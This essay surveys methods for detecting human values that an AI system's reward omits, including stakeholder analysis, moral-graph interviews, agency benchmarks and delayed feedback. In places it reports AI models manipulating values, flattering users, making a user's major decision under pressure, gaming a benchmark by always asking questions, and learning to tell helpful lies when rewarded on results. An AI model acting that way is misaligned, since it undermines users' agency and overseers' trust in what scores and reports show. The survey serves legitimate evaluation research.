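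The robot experiments mostly used physical features such as distance, height and tilt, which a computer can calculate from positions, so they provide no direct evidence that the methods would detect a concern for dignity or status. Oh's study in Odisha shows that identity can strongly affect people's choices, since men turned down tasks linked to other castes far more often than similar tasks at the same pay. A model based only on pay and effort would have explained those refusals badly. But Oh had surveyed local norms first and designed the comparisons around them, so the study does not show that a system could have discovered caste identity from the refusals alone.

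A direct test would hide a known social concern from the system. Researchers could ask managers to choose between realistic rosters that differ in consultation as well as cost, give the system only the costs, and see whether its estimate of β falls. They would also need a comparison group whose rosters differ only in cost, to measure how often the estimate falls because of ordinary noise. Twelve people per experiment, the usual number in this research, would probably be too few, because managers are likely to disagree more about consultation than about how to carry a cup.

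Even a method that reliably detects a missing feature does not show that the feature belongs in the reward. A manager who keeps passing over the best-scoring roster may be choosing rosters her staff helped to settle, or ones that give her friends the best shifts. The scoring formula would explain her choices equally badly in both cases, so someone would have to ask her and her staff why she made them.

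## Detecting missing values by asking people and testing systems

A manager's choice of roster cannot show what her staff would have chosen, or what matters to residents who never see a roster. To learn about values like these, researchers can interview the people a system affects, test the system in situations where it might neglect a value, or ask people later whether they regret the result.

### People who never rate the system

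Preference data come from a system's users or from paid raters, but the system can affect other people too. A care home's staff roster, for example, affects residents, whose usual carer may be away for a week, and the families of night staff. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, starts by listing both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it. Designers work out how the system could help or harm each group and which values are at stake. They then interview or observe members of each group, study which features support or hinder those values, and repeat the process as the design changes.

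A 2006 study by Friedman and colleagues applied the method to a camera that filmed a public plaza and showed the live view in nearby offices. The office workers were direct stakeholders and the passers-by were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza and interviewed 120 people from both groups. Most wanted some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men had concerns. A reward based on how much the office workers enjoyed the view would have left out those concerns.

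In the care home, the same exercise might identify a daughter who visits on Sundays and wants someone on duty who knows her mother. Ratings and past roster choices would not show that wish. But designers write the list of stakeholders, and they can overlook a group just as the managers overlooked consultation. The method also gives them no rule for choosing between groups whose values conflict.

### Asking what people attend to

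People asked about their values often answer with a slogan or a single word such as "respect", which tells a designer little. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview that gets more specific answers. The paper defines a person's values by what they pay attention to when making a choice, counting only what they care about for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second concern reflects a value.

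Their method has five steps:

1. Each participant picks one of three difficult questions for a chatbot and says what the chatbot should consider. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and a third person asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asks about similar choices the participant has made, the good that a rule is meant to protect, or what someone she admires would attend to.
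3. The interviewer turns her answers into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. She edits it until she is satisfied.
4. After merging duplicate cards, the researchers have GPT-4 write stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

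A new value counts as wiser than an old one if someone who adopts it no longer needs the old one, because the new value covers what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Suppose a care-home manager's card is about giving staff plenty of warning, and a nurse's is about finding out what someone would lose from a change before deciding on it. Staff might judge the nurse's value wiser, because a manager who asks first will also learn how much warning people need.

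The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. A value gains support from each arrow that leads to it, and gains more if the arrow comes from a value with strong support. A value that few people proposed can therefore rank first.

The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and politics. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. On the abortion question, some values from women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

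The figures on representation and fairness show that people approved of the process, but people can approve of a process that misses some values. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can affect the results. Researchers could check for this by giving other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

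The participants came from the general public, but no ten-year-olds helped decide how to handle children who refuse to do homework. A care home could use its list of stakeholders to decide whom to interview, which would bring in residents and night staff. It would still need to be careful in drawing the arrows that show which values are wiser. If night staff were a tenth of the participants, everyone else could outvote them on which value is wiser for planning night shifts.

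### Testing support for human agency

Once someone has named a value, researchers can test whether a system respects it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her actions. They tested 25 models, the newest from 2025, on six behaviours they chose.

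| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
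| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 queries from a few examples and a randomly chosen detail about the user's situation. It rated their quality, and the researchers kept the best 2,000. A program sorted these into 500 clusters of similar queries and picked the most typical query from each. This gave 3,000 tests across the six behaviours.

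Another model, o3, graded the answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost some for each listed fault. In one test of whether models encourage learning, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions, and kept all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku lost seven points for explaining the answer outright, and its other faults brought its score down to zero.

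No developer's models scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest average for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

The test of value manipulation comes closest to the case of Marta, the cook who turned down a raise to keep cooking, because it shows whether an assistant steers people toward the money. The researchers avoided values from political and religious debates because these often affect other people's interests and can trigger refusals. But an assistant that accepts an uncontroversial value such as a love of palindromes might still treat Marta's pride in her craft as a mistake to correct.

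To check the AI grader, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader agreed with the average human rating more closely (0.58) than individual raters agreed with the average of the others (0.32). But the raters disagreed so much that their average is a weak standard. The researchers also reviewed cases where the grader and the raters differed, and tended to side with the grader.

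### A benchmark built from 26 others

HumanAgencyBench grades one answer at a time, but some harms appear only after a user has pressed the model for several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models in conversations of up to six turns. It drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench. Each metric describes a helpful or a harmful behaviour.

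The researchers tested each of the 809 metrics on all ten models in three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and pushed the model toward failure, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The table shows how often models passed across all metrics and in five of the benchmark's 14 subareas.

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
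|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Culture and identity | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |

Models differed less in helpfulness than in avoiding harm. The rate of avoiding harmful behaviour ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In the bias subarea, unusually, models avoided discriminating more often than they actively supported fairness. No subarea is named after dignity or status, though some metrics may touch on them.

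In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and a more promising one far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra at first helped the user compare them. As the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the model wrote "Turn down this offer." When the user challenged this change, the model wrote that it had sounded too certain, then returned to the trade-offs. A grader who saw only the last answer would have missed the failure.

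The evidence that the AI judge is accurate is weaker than the number of conversations suggests. The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, but that figure seems to come from only the four metrics that several experts had reviewed. On those metrics, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time. Experts judged the conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in 10. The judge was also one of the ten models tested and belongs to the same family as the top scorer, so it may have rated answers like its own too highly.

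On seven metrics about intruding on users' planning, every model showed the harmful behaviour in every conversation. This looks suspicious, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the scoring before blaming the models. They also stress that the simulated users were deliberately pushy, so the failure rates do not measure how often these problems occur in ordinary use. Passing a metric for agency also does not show that anyone became more independent.

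Both benchmarks test chatbots, but the care-home scheduler acts without talking to anyone. In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) propose grading such systems on what they do, for example whether they ask before taking an irreversible step, but report no results.

### When a test becomes a target

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimize for HumanAgencyBench scores, and the test for clarifying questions shows why. Every query in it lacks crucial information, so a model could do well by always asking for more details, even though this would annoy users who had already explained everything. A reward based on this test would not account for the time users spend answering unnecessary questions.

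Scores can also depend on the exact form of the test. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, well above other models of its time. Its score dropped after almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit. A developer who chose it for this behaviour might have seen little of it in a finished product, where the model would normally receive extra instructions.

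Archiwaranguprok and colleagues are more open to using test results in training, and suggest that developers could feed failures on autonomy or dependence back into their models. They also publish an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades for each model, which gives companies a commercial reason to raise their scores. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have stopped its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a low public grade might have prompted it to build one. But once a company trains on a test, a better grade is weaker evidence that users are better off.

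Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training. The code behind HumanAgencyBench is public, so an auditor can generate new queries that no developer has seen. New queries will not help if the list of faults stays the same, because a model that always asks a question would still pass. The auditor would also need cases where the usual good behaviour is wrong, and evidence about what happens to real users.

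### Asking again later

Two weeks after a chatbot reassured Tom about calling Leila lazy, he would know how she had reacted. Researchers have tested whether feedback that accounts for such consequences makes a better reward.

In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared the usual immediate feedback on a chatbot's advice with feedback that evaluators gave after seeing plausible simulated consequences. The advice covered shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on the later feedback served users better. Simulation avoids waiting for real consequences, and it works well when the consequence is that a product lacks a feature the buyer needs. Predicting how Leila would react is much harder, so for advice like Tom's, developers would probably need real follow-ups.

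Timing also seemed to matter in the experiment on writing with AI. People who had copied the AI's output became less satisfied only when they had to write without it. Timing seemed to matter on Claude.ai too, where ratings were low once distorted judgments or actions had led to consequences. But those ratings came from different conversations, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Follow-up surveys can overstate endorsement if people with regrets are less likely to reply. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot-written message, and 90 of them rate it highly at once. Two weeks later, 60 still endorse it and 40 regret it. If half of the first group but only a quarter of the second answer the follow-up, the developer hears from 30 people who endorse the message and 10 who regret it. Endorsement then appears to be 75%, which is closer to the true 60% than the initial 90% was, but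 still too high.

People may also approve of a change afterward because the system influenced them, as could happen if the home persuaded Marta that modern cooks supervise machines. If the home asked her before the change what she would consider a bad result, it could compare her later answer with her earlier one.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should evaluate AI advice by its results instead of by approval, judging a business plan, for example, by whether the business succeeds. But they point out that a system rewarded only for results would learn to tell helpful lies. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits can get patients to keep taking it, and they may be grateful afterwards. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint rather than as one goal among several. Asking people for their judgement later requires the same constraint, since they can sincerely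 endorse a good result without learning that someone deceived them.

### Which values to put back

Suppose interviews at the care home reveal that several senior nurses don't want to share a break table with the cleaners. The scheduler's reward omits this wish, just as it omits consultation. The scheduler could easily grant the wish by staggering breaks, but that would mean treating the cleaners as inferiors.

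Kazeev and Phan believe that many widely held values are of this kind. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A system that faithfully reflected local values would have to accommodate such views wherever they prevail. Negotiation might not help, because people who hold these values would take part.

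They therefore want developers to train every AI system to meet a fixed minimum. Competence is the objective, while factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the system may pursue it. Beyond that minimum, a system should adapt to its users by following local conventions and respecting real disagreements, such as how much weight to give family duty. A value is adaptable if no outside standard shows which side is right and the system can serve either side without falling below the minimum.

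Edelman and colleagues take the pluralist side and want to restrict what can count as a value without choosing between visions of a good life, much as grammar restricts the form of sentences but not what people say with them. Their thick models of value would leave out passing tastes and addictions, and communities could debate the reasons that the models record. They object that a model of preferences alone can represent a society's rejection of slavery only as one ranking replacing another.

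The break table is a difficult case for both views. The nurses' wish is neither a passing taste nor an addiction, and it may belong to a long-standing practice, so it might satisfy a rule about what counts as a value. The pluralists would then have to rely on argument. An interviewer could ask what good the separate table protects. If the nurses want to discuss residents in confidence, the home can give them a private room without excluding the cleaners from breaks. If they enjoy ranking above the cleaners, the wish has no harmless part to satisfy. But nurses who know this would probably cite confidentiality either way, and a values card could then make the wish look more respectable than it is.

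The fixed floor also seems to permit what the nurses want. Staggering breaks requires no false statement and would be legal in many places. Kazeev and Phan say that commitments like theirs keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation, but none of their four commitments is to people's equal standing. Their principle of lawfulness forbids arbitrary exceptions, but a rule that sends every cleaner to a separate room has no exceptions. They also say that no outside standard can settle values about gender roles. A floor that protects the cleaners would need to include equal dignity, which rests on a moral judgment rather than a benchmark.

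The two sides are closer than they seem. Kazeev and Phan note that leading pluralists already accept some limits, such as excluding hateful answers. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. The care home could likewise record every value it finds, including the nurses' wish, and decide separately which ones to serve. It should not grant that wish, but recording it would show managers that the cleaners' dignity needs protection.

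### What each method can find

The methods have different blind spots, so a care home would learn more by combining two or three of them than by repeating one.

| Method | Values it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for choices that the reward cannot explain | Values people act on without naming them | Values that no available option serves, and those of people who have no choice to make |
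| Auditing preference data and reward models | Values that raters or reward models favour or penalize, including biases about race and gender | Values absent from the audit's categories and from the answers under comparison |
| Stakeholder analysis | Concerns of people who never use the system, such as privacy or continuity of care | Groups that nobody thinks to list |
| Moral-graph interviews | Reasons behind a choice, including dignity, identity and fair procedure | Concerns that the chosen questions do not raise, and motives people hide, such as a wish for rank |
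| Behavioural tests | Neglect of a value that someone has already named, such as agency | Values that nobody has named, and effects on users' lives |
| Delayed judgement | Losses that become clear with time, such as a damaged friendship or sense of self | Losses people never notice or have come to accept, and harm to others unless someone asks them |
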